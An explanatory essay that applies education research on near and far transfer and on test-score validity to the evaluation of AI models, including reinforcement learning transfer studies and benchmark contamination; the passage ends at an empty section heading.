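# What education research on near and far transfer implies for AI evaluations

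## What do transfer and validity mean, for students and for AI models?

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one thing has on performance at another. For example, a pupil who uses what she learned about fractions at school to halve a recipe at home has transferred that learning. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since the start of the twentieth century. Transfer matters to education because schools teach most things for later use outside the lesson. Teachers seldom see that later use, so they rely on tests. A second body of research covers what a test score means and what anyone can safely conclude from it.

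People now judge AI models much as they judge students. A company that builds a model, or a government that worries about it, gives the model a set of tasks and uses the score to draw conclusions about work the model has not done yet. Whether those conclusions are sound depends on how far learning carries over to new tasks and how well the score supports people's interpretation of it.

### Near and far transfer

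The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines transfer as the ability to extend learning from one context to new ones. Perkins and Salomon's broader definition, which appears in the University of Delaware's *Definitions of Transfer*, also covers learning that undermines performance elsewhere, known as negative transfer. The National Research Council gives a classic example, an experiment by Luchins and Luchins in which people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. One group first worked through five problems that could all be solved with the same roundabout formula. On later problems with a much shorter solution, 74 percent of the adults in that group kept using the long formula, compared with none of the adults without that practice.

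Before concluding that people failed to transfer a method, a researcher has to check that they learned it. Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, had 178 people study a probability problem and later try to solve the same problem alongside new ones. Nearly 11 percent could not solve the original. If those people also fail on a new problem, it is more likely that they never learned the method than that they failed to transfer it.

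Near transfer is applying what was learned to tasks and settings much like the original ones. Far transfer is applying it to tasks or settings that differ in several ways. The difference is one of degree, and researchers disagree on where transfer begins. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, reviewed 122 experiments on practice tests. They excluded studies in which only the date or the room had changed, because they considered remembering something a week later to be ordinary learning. Other researchers count both kinds of change as transfer. LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, trace part of the continuing disagreement to the word "context". Memory researchers often use it to mean the physical surroundings, while researchers on educational training usually use it to mean how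 similar the materials or mental operations are.

### Nine ways for two tasks to differ

Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* that a century of debate about far transfer had made almost no progress because each side cited studies that differed from the other side's in ways nobody had specified. They proposed nine dimensions for classifying any study, and they thought it misguided to look for one overall figure for the size of far transfer.

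Three of the dimensions concern content, meaning what carries over. The learned skill may be a specific procedure, a general principle or something in between. The performance change may be an improvement in speed, accuracy or choice of approach. Memory demands are how much the learner must do unprompted, from only carrying out a method someone else has pointed out to also recognising that earlier learning applies and recalling it. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training for older people, summarises Barnett and Ceci's expectations that transfer is most likely from a deep principle to a specific task, between tasks with similar requirements, and when memory demands are low.

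The other six dimensions concern context. Knowledge domain is the subject area, where biology is closer to botany than science is to art. Physical context is the place, and temporal context is how much time has passed. Functional context is the purpose of the activity, such as coursework or shopping. Social context is whether people work alone or with others. Modality is the form of the task, such as listening to a lecture, taking a multiple-choice test or talking.

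*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns basic genetics in an introductory course, goes home for the winter break and discusses with a relative the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The review classifies this case on the six context dimensions. The subject matter and date are close to those of the course, but the place is different and the form has changed from exam questions to conversation.

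A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, they run it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. In fine-tuning, they continue this process on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, the attempts are graded, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the highly graded ones more likely. The grades may come from human raters, another model, or a program that checks whether code works. After release, developers usually leave the weights unchanged, and anything the model picks up in a conversation comes from the text it is given.

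Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model on short Python programming puzzles with automatically checked solutions. Six months later, a company uses the model to fix a bug in its billing software.

| Dimension | Genetics student | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A principle: how parents pass on gene variants | Mostly procedures for writing and checking code, perhaps some general principles of fault-finding |
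| Performance change | Accuracy of the estimate | Share of faults it repairs |
| Memory demands | High: nobody mentions the course | Fairly high: the request describes a symptom and names no method |
| Knowledge domain | Near | Near in programming language, farther in subject (billing rules) |
| Physical context | Far: classroom to family home | No body and no room; the closest match is a new software environment |
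| Temporal context | Fairly near: the same semester | Six months, but with no forgetting |
| Functional context | Far: coursework to family talk | Far: graded puzzles to paid work |
| Social context | Near: one person learns, one person explains | Farther: working alone to working with staff who answer questions |
| Modality | Far: written exam to conversation | Text in both cases, but one short program becomes a long series of commands |

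Most rows apply to the model about as well as to the student, but the physical and temporal rows are harder to apply. A gap of months matters for a student largely because people forget, and a model with fixed weights does not forget over time. Its information does go out of date, which is a different problem from forgetting. For example, the billing software may use a code library that did not exist when the model's training ended.

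A more serious problem is that near and far describe distance from what the learner has already learned, which is hard to establish for a model. A teacher knows roughly what the genetics course covered, but outsiders can rarely inspect a model's pretraining text, which may include thousands of discussions of billing faults. A task that looks far from the puzzles may be very close to something else in the training data. Success on the billing fault would then not show that the puzzles had helped. To find out, someone would have to compare the model before and after the puzzle training.

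### What a score can support

A test is a sample from a domain, meaning the whole body of knowledge, skill or behaviour about which the test should support conclusions. This is a wider sense of the word than in Barnett and Ceci's "knowledge domain". For example, suppose the domain is a list of 10,000 words and a teacher tests pupils on 50 of them, drawn at random. A pupil who knows 6,000 of the 10,000 will get about 30 right, give or take three or four. The teacher wants to know how well the pupil knows the other 9,950 words, and the sample is informative about them as long as the draw was fair and nobody knew in advance which words would come up.

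Few domains have a complete list of tasks to draw from, so test writers have to choose which to include. No one has catalogued every problem in algebra, let alone every job a programmer might do. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that the tasks must be relevant and that the set as a whole must represent the domain. Test writers can aim to represent what people in the field usually do, or they can concentrate on what separates experts from everyone else, and the two aims lead to different tests.

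Validity is how well the evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, insisted that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. Scores depend on who answers the questions and in what setting, as well as on the questions. A low score on an arithmetic test made up of word problems may be good evidence that a pupil will struggle with similar written problems. For a pupil who arrived in the country last month and may not read the language well, the same score is poor evidence about multiplication. It makes little sense to ask whether the test "is valid" until someone has said what they want to conclude from it and about whom.

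Messick described two ways that an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. The test may leave out important parts of what it is supposed to measure, or something irrelevant may affect the scores. For example, heavy reading demands make a science test harder for poor readers, however much science they know. Irrelevant factors can also make a test too easy. Messick's example is a sight-reading exercise for musicians in which some candidates happen to have practised the piece, so their scores overstate how well they read unfamiliar music. The counterpart in AI is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers.

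Much AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that people use to compare models. Messick's point applies to these benchmarks. A score on a coding benchmark might be adequate for choosing between two models but far too weak to justify letting either one change a bank's software unsupervised.

Evaluators also distinguish tests by purpose. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A safety evaluation tests whether a model could cause harm, or how it tends to behave. The categories overlap, since a test of whether a model can break into a computer network measures a capability and serves a safety purpose. The difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do matters more for interpreting scores. A model that breaks into the network once, unaided, has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave it bad instructions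 or poor tools. When a test measures a tendency, good results are harder to interpret. A model that behaves honestly in a hundred test conversations has shown that it can be honest, but how well those conversations predict its usual behavior depends on how closely they resemble the ones it will have in use.

### Three claims that people run together

When a school or an AI company reports good scores, readers tend to draw three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is about prediction, that those who score high on the test also do well elsewhere. A researcher can check this by comparing many test-takers' scores with their later performance. The second is about transfer, that training on one task improves performance on another. Checking this requires comparing learners who had the training with similar learners who did not. The third is about gains, that a rise in scores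 reflects a rise of similar size in the whole domain. The usual way to check this is to give a second test of the same domain for which nobody has prepared.

The vocabulary test shows how scores can still predict which pupils know more words while overstating how much they have learned. Ana knows 4,000 of the 10,000 words, Ben 6,000 and Chloe 8,000. Assume that the 50 words on the test are a perfect sample, so the three score 20, 30 and 40. Their teacher has seen the test and drills the class on its words, and each pupil learns half of the ones they had missed. On the retest they score 35, 40 and 45. The average has risen from 60 percent to 80 percent, which suggests an average gain of 2,000 words, but the average vocabulary has grown only from 6,000 words to 6,010. Education researchers call this kind of rise score inflation. The correlation between score and vocabulary is still a perfect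 1, so a researcher who checked only whether high scorers had large vocabularies would find nothing wrong.

The test scores are still predictive here because the teacher drilled everyone. If Ana alone had received the word list and learned all of it, she would have scored 50 and overtaken Chloe, who knows twice as many words. Some AI developers prepare more for a benchmark than others, so a ranking of models can have both problems.

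Performance in one area can also predict performance in another without any transfer between them. Around 1900, many educators believed that learning Latin trained the mind in general, a doctrine known as formal discipline. Pupils who excelled at Latin may well have excelled at mathematics too, but able and hard-working pupils tend to do well in both, so the pattern would appear even if Latin lessons did nothing for mathematics. Similarly, a model trained with more computing power and data will often beat an older one at both coding and law, but this does not show that training on code improves legal reasoning.

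A large, real improvement at a trained task may not carry over to other tasks. The National Research Council describes a college student who practised memorising strings of digits for more than a year and went from recalling about seven digits to 70 or more. The student knew many winning times from famous track races and had learned to break the strings into race times. With strings of letters, the student could recall only about seven. Anyone who read the digit score as a measure of general memory would have wrongly concluded that the student's memory had improved tenfold.

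The definitions of transfer and validity need almost no change to fit AI models. Messick even allowed for scores that describe objects and institutions as well as persons. But the evidence behind human tests does not carry over as easily. In a chapter published by the OECD, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman argues that mainstream ability testing is poorly suited to deciding whether AI can replace people, because psychologists developed it to predict differences between individuals. A question that every adult answers correctly is useless for that purpose, so test writers tend to drop it. This does little harm when the candidates are human, because an employer who hires a lawyer based on a legal reasoning test can assume that the lawyer can also count the chairs in a meeting room. Employers can't assume this about a model, so someone has to test its basic skills as well.

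## How far does human learning transfer to new problems?

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested the doctrine of formal discipline in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles, learning the true area after each guess, until they were much better at it. They then guessed the areas of other shapes. Most people improved less on those than on the rectangles, and some did not improve at all.

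The skill could be even narrower. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres and half that for areas of 42. With ten guesses at each size, one such gap could easily be luck, but four of the six sets of guesses had too many large gaps for luck to be a plausible explanation. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads from one task to another only where the two share identical elements. In Thorndike's example, addition helps with multiplication because multiplying requires some adding.

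### Identical elements or general principles

The psychologist Charles Judd thought that general principles could carry over too. In an experiment he described in 1908, fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw small darts at an underwater target. Water bends light, so the target is not quite where it appears to be, by an amount that depends on its depth. Only one of the two groups was taught the theory of refraction. With the target twelve inches down, the groups did about equally well. When the depth was reduced to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

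Judd gave no scores and did not say how many boys took part. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried something similar with ninety eighth-grade boys, using an air gun because darts tended to bounce off the water. Each boy shot at a target six inches underwater until he could hit it reliably, then did the same with a target at two inches. Boys with no explanation needed an average of 9.1 shots at the first depth and 6.0 at the second. Boys who had read about refraction, including a sentence on the effect of depth, needed 7.7 and 4.6. The explanation reduced the average by about 1.4 shots at each depth, but with thirty boys per group, only the difference at the second depth was clearly more than chance. The untaught boys improved as much as the taught ones from the first depth to the second, by about three shots, whereas Judd had reported that practice at the first depth did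 not help untaught boys at all.

The two theories are closer than they seem. Thorndike counted ideas about method and general principles among the most important identical elements, so knowledge of refraction could be an element that the two depths share. But a theory this flexible can explain almost any result after the fact. *Transfer: Training for Performance*, a chapter published by the National Academies, points out that the reasoning is circular if a researcher observes transfer and then works out which elements must have been identical.

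### Noticing and applying

A principle is only useful if it comes to mind at the right moment. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this with a medical puzzle. A doctor has a ray that can destroy a patient's stomach tumour, but at the necessary strength it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. A weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

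Before trying the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up a large force but let small groups pass, so the general sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. Of the students who read this story and heard that it might help, 76 percent found all or part of the solution, compared with 8 percent of those who read no story. The rate was 49 percent for another group, who read a version in which the general divides the army to put on an impressive parade. The manoeuvre was the same, but staging a parade was less like the doctor's problem than capturing a fortress was.

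In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, including the one about the attack, for what they thought was a memory test. They then tried the tumour problem. Twelve students got a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 solved it, and Gick and Holyoak thought that perhaps only one of those had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so forgetting cannot explain the difference. Twelve of the 15 without the hint said it had not occurred to them to use the stories. The groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

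*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical rates for experiments of this kind. About 10 percent of people solve the problem with no story, 30 percent with a story but no hint, and 75 percent with a story and a hint. Roughly 20 people in 100 therefore make the connection unaided, and another 45 can use the story after a hint. Noticing the connection involves retrieving the story from memory and seeing that it is relevant. Applying the story means matching its parts to those of the problem (the fortress to the tumour, the soldiers to the rays) and adapting the general's plan to fit.

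Holyoak and Koh distinguish a problem's surface features, which play no part in the solution, from its structural features, which determine what will work. Whether the target is a fortress or a tumour is a surface feature, while whether the attack can come from several sides is a structural one. They found that both kinds of similarity affected whether people thought of an earlier problem unprompted. Once someone had pointed out that the earlier problem was relevant, structural similarity mattered more.

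When two problems are superficially similar, people can connect them days later. Some psychology students at the University of Michigan had a textbook that explained the tumour problem. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, they came to a laboratory and read about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would crack the glass. Lasers have much more in common with X-rays than armies do, and without any hint, 81 percent of the students proposed using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10 percent of students whose textbook did not cover the tumour problem.

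School exercises often don't require pupils to notice which method a problem needs. A pupil who reaches the questions at the end of a chapter on percentages already knows what method to use, so a good mark shows only that she can apply it. The exercise doesn't test whether she would think of percentages when comparing two loans, and it gives her no practice at doing so.

### Is transfer rare, or proportional to what tasks share?

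In the opening chapter of *Transfer on Trial* (1993), the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that most studies fail to find transfer and that the rest find it only "by the most generous of criteria" (quoted in Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, 2005). Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation. By a strict standard, students who solve the tumour problem after a hint might not count, because the experimenter has pointed out the connection for them. Detterman's practical advice, quoted by Econlib (2011), was "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them."

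Schwartz and colleagues object that defining transfer as repeating an old behaviour on a new problem is too narrow, because someone who adapts an old method to suit the new problem counts as a failure. They would also give credit when earlier learning leaves someone better prepared to learn something new.

Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed a way to predict how much learning transfers between tasks. They described a skill as a collection of production rules, each with a condition and an action. A rule for a text editor might be "if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is at the start of it, press these keys." Learning transfers between two tasks to the extent that they use the same rules. *Training for Performance* reports that, in their main experiment, Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules that could simulate editing in three different programs. Some rules applied to all three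 programs, some to two, and some to only one. People learned the programs in various orders, and how much learning one helped with the next depended strongly on how many of the necessary rules they already knew. Because Singley and Anderson had written out the rules, they could predict transfer from them and avoid the circular reasoning that had troubled Thorndike's theory.

Two tasks can share many more or many fewer rules than they appear to. Logan and Klapp had people practise sums such as A + 2 = C for twelve sessions of nearly 500 problems each. At first people counted through the alphabet, and each extra step took them about half a second. By the twelfth session, it took less than a tenth of that. When they were then given ten new letters, their times returned almost to where they had started, apparently because they had memorised answers. In an experiment by MacKay, people fluent in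 English and German said a new sentence twelve times in one language, getting steadily faster. When they switched to the other language, they were just as fast. Nearly every mouth movement had changed, but they were already well practised at speaking both languages, so they only had to learn the sentence's meaning, which stayed the same.

Production rules also suggest why people miss connections. If a rule's condition is too specific, such as "if an army has to attack a fortress", a problem about a tumour will not trigger it. The approach is limited because someone has to write out the rules for both tasks, which was feasible for text editors but would be very hard for a task like managing a school.

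Detterman's position implies that training on one task will usually do little for another, while Singley and Anderson's implies that transfer could range from none to nearly complete, depending on the pair of tasks. The text editor results support Singley and Anderson, although the editors are closely related. Both positions would predict very little transfer between tasks with as little visible overlap as chess and school mathematics.

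### Chess, music and brain training

Schools have taken up chess and music partly in the hope of raising marks in other subjects, and companies sell games meant to improve memory in general. Sala and Gobet combined the results of many studies of chess lessons, music lessons and training in working memory, which people use to hold information in mind while working with it, as in mental arithmetic. The average benefits for children's cognitive and academic skills were small to moderate. However, better-designed studies found smaller benefits, and Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs.

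Other reviews have mostly reached similar conclusions, according to the survey of the field in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026). Two meta-analyses of music training found no significant far transfer to cognitive outcomes after accounting for study quality. Kassai and colleagues found that training executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention and impulses, had large benefits on tasks like the trained ones but no significant benefit on distant ones. Learning to program is an exception, as a meta-analysis by Scherer and colleagues (2019) found positive far transfer. Programming involves a fair amount of planning and mathematics, so it may have more in common with the tests than chess does.

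Weaker and stronger study designs differ mainly in what the comparison group does. With a passive control group, some children have chess lessons and the rest carry on as usual. The chess players also get an enthusiastic new teacher and a break in routine, and they may try harder on the final test because they know that people expect them to improve. An active control group gets these things too, from lessons in something like drama or draughts. Suppose that over a term the passive group gains 3 points in mathematics, the draughts players 6 and the chess players 7. The chess players have gained 4 points more than the passive group but only 1 more than the draughts players, so only 1 of the 4 points is due to chess itself.

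A head teacher who just wants higher marks might reasonably care about all 4 points, but only one of them supports the claim that chess teaches children to reason mathematically.

A study with no control group can greatly overstate transfer, because people improve at tests by taking them repeatedly. In 1911 W. G. Sleight published an experiment in which girls of about twelve practised memorising poetry, tables or the gist of prose passages for a total of twelve hours. They and an untrained group took ten memory tests before, during and after the training. Practice on the tests led to an average gain of 52 points, and the training added between 5 and 10.

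### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

Transfer can fail even within one subject. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in India and 471 schoolchildren. The market children could do the arithmetic they needed for selling but struggled with school-style sums, while the schoolchildren could do those sums but struggled with market problems.

Together, the two failures suggest that the market children and the schoolchildren had learned different procedures. If the market children were just weaker at mathematics, they should have done worse on both kinds of problem, and if the market problems were just easier, the schoolchildren should have managed them. To price 800 grams of something that costs 40 rupees a kilo, a seller might take a fifth off the price, 8 rupees, and charge 32, while a pupil might write down 40 × 0.8 and multiply. These methods share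 hardly any steps, so on Singley and Anderson's account there is little to transfer. An examiner who used only one kind of problem would have badly underestimated one of the groups.

Nobody assigned these children to a market or a classroom at random, so the groups surely differed in other ways. There is also some evidence that schooling helps people with non-routine work. Schwartz and colleagues describe a study of Brazilian bookmakers. The bookmakers all handled ordinary bets in much the same way, but those with more schooling were better at devising methods for unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, and people who stay in school longer may have been more adaptable to begin with.

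### From reading to mathematics

The trial that Gilbert and Kim analyse is one of the better cases for far transfer because it was large and randomised. It tested the Model of Reading Engagement, a programme that uses science and social studies lessons to build children's reading and their connected knowledge of a topic. The trial included 2,870 pupils, in first grade at the start, from 30 schools in a large district in the south-eastern United States. The pandemic changed the plan so that every school received the third-grade materials, and the trial therefore compares three years of the programme with one. Pupils who had three years did better in reading, and also on the state mathematics test in fourth grade, 14 months after the programme had ended.

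Gilbert and Kim wanted to know how reading lessons could have raised mathematics scores. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated how much the programme had improved third-grade reading, and how strongly third-grade reading was related to fourth-grade mathematics among otherwise similar pupils. About half of the effect on mathematics appeared to run through broad reading ability, and none of that half through knowledge of the particular topics in the lessons. The schools were randomised but the improvements in reading were not, so this estimate depends on assumptions about how else better readers differ from other pupils. Gilbert and Kim found that it held up even when they allowed for strong hidden differences.

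The wording of the mathematics questions may explain the gain. The published versions of the test contain no bare arithmetic. In one question, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, 879 more than on Thursday, and pupils have to work out Thursday's order. A child who can subtract may still add the numbers on seeing the word "more". Better readers will make that mistake less often. Whether this counts as far transfer depends on what the test is supposed to measure. If understanding a problem in words is part of mathematics, the children got better at mathematics. If the test is supposed to measure calculation, some of the gain came from the reading demands of the questions, which Messick would have called irrelevant.

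Several other programmes have had similar results. Researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread out. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In California, training teachers in the science of reading, along with other support, raised third-grade scores by 0.14 standard deviations in English and 0.11 in mathematics. A reading comprehension programme that Fuchs and colleagues tested in 2024 raised scores by about one standard deviation on the researchers' own reading measures and about half of one on mathematical word problems. These effects are very large, but pupils took the tests immediately after the programme, and the tests were close to what it taught.

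### What makes transfer more likely

Transfer is most reliable when both tasks require something the learner can already do well. Reading skill, for example, helps with word problems because solving them requires reading. When the tasks share an idea rather than a routine, the learner also has to recognise that idea in an unfamiliar form, and how people study examples affects their ability to do so.

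Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tried several ways of getting people to draw a general idea from one story, including stating the principle for them. Having people read two stories with the same solution and describe what they had in common worked better than giving them only one story. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, then tested whether the benefit came from the second story or from the comparison. All the students in the table below read two stories and then tried the tumour problem, which about 10 percent of people solve without a story.

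| When they tried the problem | Compared the stories? | Solved it unprompted | Solved it in total, including after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Yes | 47% | 68% |
| Immediately | No | 16% | 74% |
| After 30 minutes on another task | Yes | 11% | 71% |
| After 30 minutes on another task | No | 10% | 58% |
| A week later in another room | Yes | 7% | 47% |
| A week later in another room | No | 6% | 38% |

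Among students who tried the problem immediately, those who had compared the stories were about three times as likely to solve it without a hint as those who had not. After a hint, the two groups did about equally well, so comparison had helped students notice the connection but made little difference to whether they could use it. The benefit disappeared when students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before trying the problem, although most of them could still solve it after a hint.

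In further experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak restored some unprompted transfer, even after a week and a change of setting. They used three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions that directed attention to the parts that mattered, and reworded the tumour problem slightly to bring out what it shared with the stories. Comparison has also worked outside this puzzle. In *A General Role for Analogical Encoding*, Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003) found that people learning to negotiate gained much more from comparing two cases than from studying the same two separately. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way to get learners to carry over relations between things rather than surface details.

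Practice tests can also improve transfer. In the experiments that Pan and Rickard reviewed, people who had practised recalling material were better at answering questions in a different format, applying what they knew, drawing inferences from it, and making medical diagnoses. The benefit was weakest for material they had read but never practised recalling, and for the kinds of problems taught through worked examples.

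Teaching people to look for general ideas can also improve transfer, though the advantage may not last. In the 1930s M. C. Barlow gave 38 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils two weeks of lessons in analysing and generalising, and tested them on interpreting fables. Their average score rose from 3.3 to 5.4, while a similar group without the lessons stayed at about 3.1. When Barlow retested some pupils from each group a year later, the trained pupils averaged 5.7 and the untrained ones 5.8.

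Barnett and Ceci were right, then, to doubt that any single figure could describe far transfer. People often apply a skill to a new problem when they have learned it well and the problem calls for the same steps. They can often apply it to a less similar problem if told that the earlier learning is relevant. Without that help, they do best when the new problem looks like the old one, or when they have compared several examples and been prompted to notice what the examples share. Most people in these experiments did not make the connection when the new problem came after a delay, in a new setting, with no hint and little surface resemblance to the old one.

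## How far does AI training transfer to new problems?

Transfer is in one way easier to study in models than in children, because a researcher can train only one of two identical copies of a model. The trained copy can't have been more able to begin with. The main difficulty is knowing what the model had learned before it was copied.

### Does mathematics training help with anything else?

Developers train models heavily on mathematics, partly because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that most had failed to transfer their gains to other subjects. Those models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics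 problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, grading only its final answers, and fine-tuned two others on worked solutions from a larger model.

All three copies improved at mathematics. The reinforcement learning copy also got better at programming, science questions and planning. Its average on four tests of more ordinary skills, such as following instructions, rose from 45.7 to 53.2 percent. The fine-tuned copies fell to 21.1 and 29.0 percent on those four tests, so they became much worse at skills they were not trained on.

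*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) then used reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table gives percentage scores before and after this training.

| Test | Qwen, first experiment | Qwen, repeat | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
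| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting made-up claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Programming and science give the clearest comparison, because the two teams' scores for the untrained Qwen nearly match. Qwen gained in both experiments, by 11 and 6 points in programming and by 15 and 5 in science. Gemma's programming score barely changed and its science score fell by two points. But Gemma had gained only two points in mathematics, so it had little learning to transfer.

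The planning scores need more caution. The two teams gave the same untrained model a test of the same name and recorded 10.7 and 54.3 percent, presumably because they asked the questions or marked the answers differently. Much of the 55-point gain in the first experiment may therefore come from the model learning to put its answers in a form the marking accepted. Some of the apparent forgetting may have a similar cause. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models, and both then scored zero at spotting made-up claims, where guessing alone should earn some marks.

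### Practice at other tasks

Programming and science are fairly close to mathematics, so Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, offer a more demanding test using tasks with less in common. They trained two small models in one of five simulated settings, including a shopping website, household chores and a simple grid world, and then tested them in all five. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the setting where a model had trained, while the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Learning transferred well within a setting. A model trained only on the easier shopping tasks went from 17.4 to 77.5 percent on the harder ones.

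The averages hide some odd results. Practice in the grid world raised the smaller model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4 percent but cut the larger model's from 28.6 to 10.3 percent, which would have been hard to predict from a description of the two tasks. Similarity between tasks still matters somewhat. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a 2026 study of six social tasks, transfer was clearest between tasks with a similar structure of interaction.

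*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports broader transfer within programming. After one round of reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with about a trillion weights, scored 5 to 20 points higher on all six outside benchmarks tested. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, which requires building a complete system over several hours. None of the training tasks were on that scale, but the benchmark has only 20 tasks, so the gain was an increase from one success to five.

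On DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add features to existing programs, the untrained model's typical failed attempt still passed 86 percent of the required checks. After training, the model was better at covering every requirement and checking its own work, and Mehta and colleagues conclude that what carried over was "a way of finishing work". That fits Singley and Anderson's account, since almost any programming job includes those steps. However, Mehta and both colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They also compared attempts from before and after training only on tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so they were bound to find improvements.

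Training on games has helped with more distant tasks. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites one study in which training on a single game improved planning, and another in which training on visual games improved performance on picture-based math and spatial problems.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, a hint helped people use a solution they had already read about. Reinforcement learning may often help a model in a similar way, by making it more likely to use methods it learned in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues investigated this by letting models try each problem up to 1,024 times. Before training on mathematics, Qwen solved 19.7 percent of a set of competition programming problems on an average try, and 63.1 percent at least once in 1,024 tries. After training, the figures were 25.8 and 63.7 percent. Training made the model more reliable on problems it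 could already sometimes solve, but barely raised the share it could solve at all. There are exceptions, such as BoxNet, a task Qwen could rarely do, where the share it solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 percent.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Chat is unlikely to teach algebra, so the ability to do algebra was probably present before this training.

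This may also explain why the same training can help with one task and hurt another. When Cheng and colleagues sorted Qwen's solutions by strategy, they found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. They argue that training makes a model favour the strategies that earned rewards, which helps with new tasks where those strategies work and hurts where they don't. People in the water-jar experiment had the same trouble after practising the long formula.

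Training helps less when a task needs steps the model has never learned. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic ways of organising data produced only small gains on harder versions that needed new operations. Training directly on the harder versions worked much better.

### Why is distance so hard to measure?

If training mostly brings out what a model already has, then whether a new task is near or far depends on the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch so that the researchers knew everything in the training data. The data were arithmetic word problems in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 steps in one setting and, for some models,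 a few two-step problems in another. The models then did reinforcement learning, split equally between the two settings. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not give the models the skill in that setting. When it made up 1 percent, they learned to solve even its 20-step problems.

For a commercial model, an outsider has almost no chance of telling 0.1 percent from 1 percent, and searching training data is difficult even when the developer publishes it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that set the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the questions in a benchmark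 drawn from programming contests. They searched all the data from the later stages of training but only 1 percent of the pretraining data, so the true figure for the contest problems is probably higher. No standard method for removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5 percent of the matches.

Training data contains so many hidden near-matches to test problems that even comparing a model before and after a round of training can't show whether the training taught a new skill or brought out one the model had learned elsewhere.

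### Small changes that matter to a model

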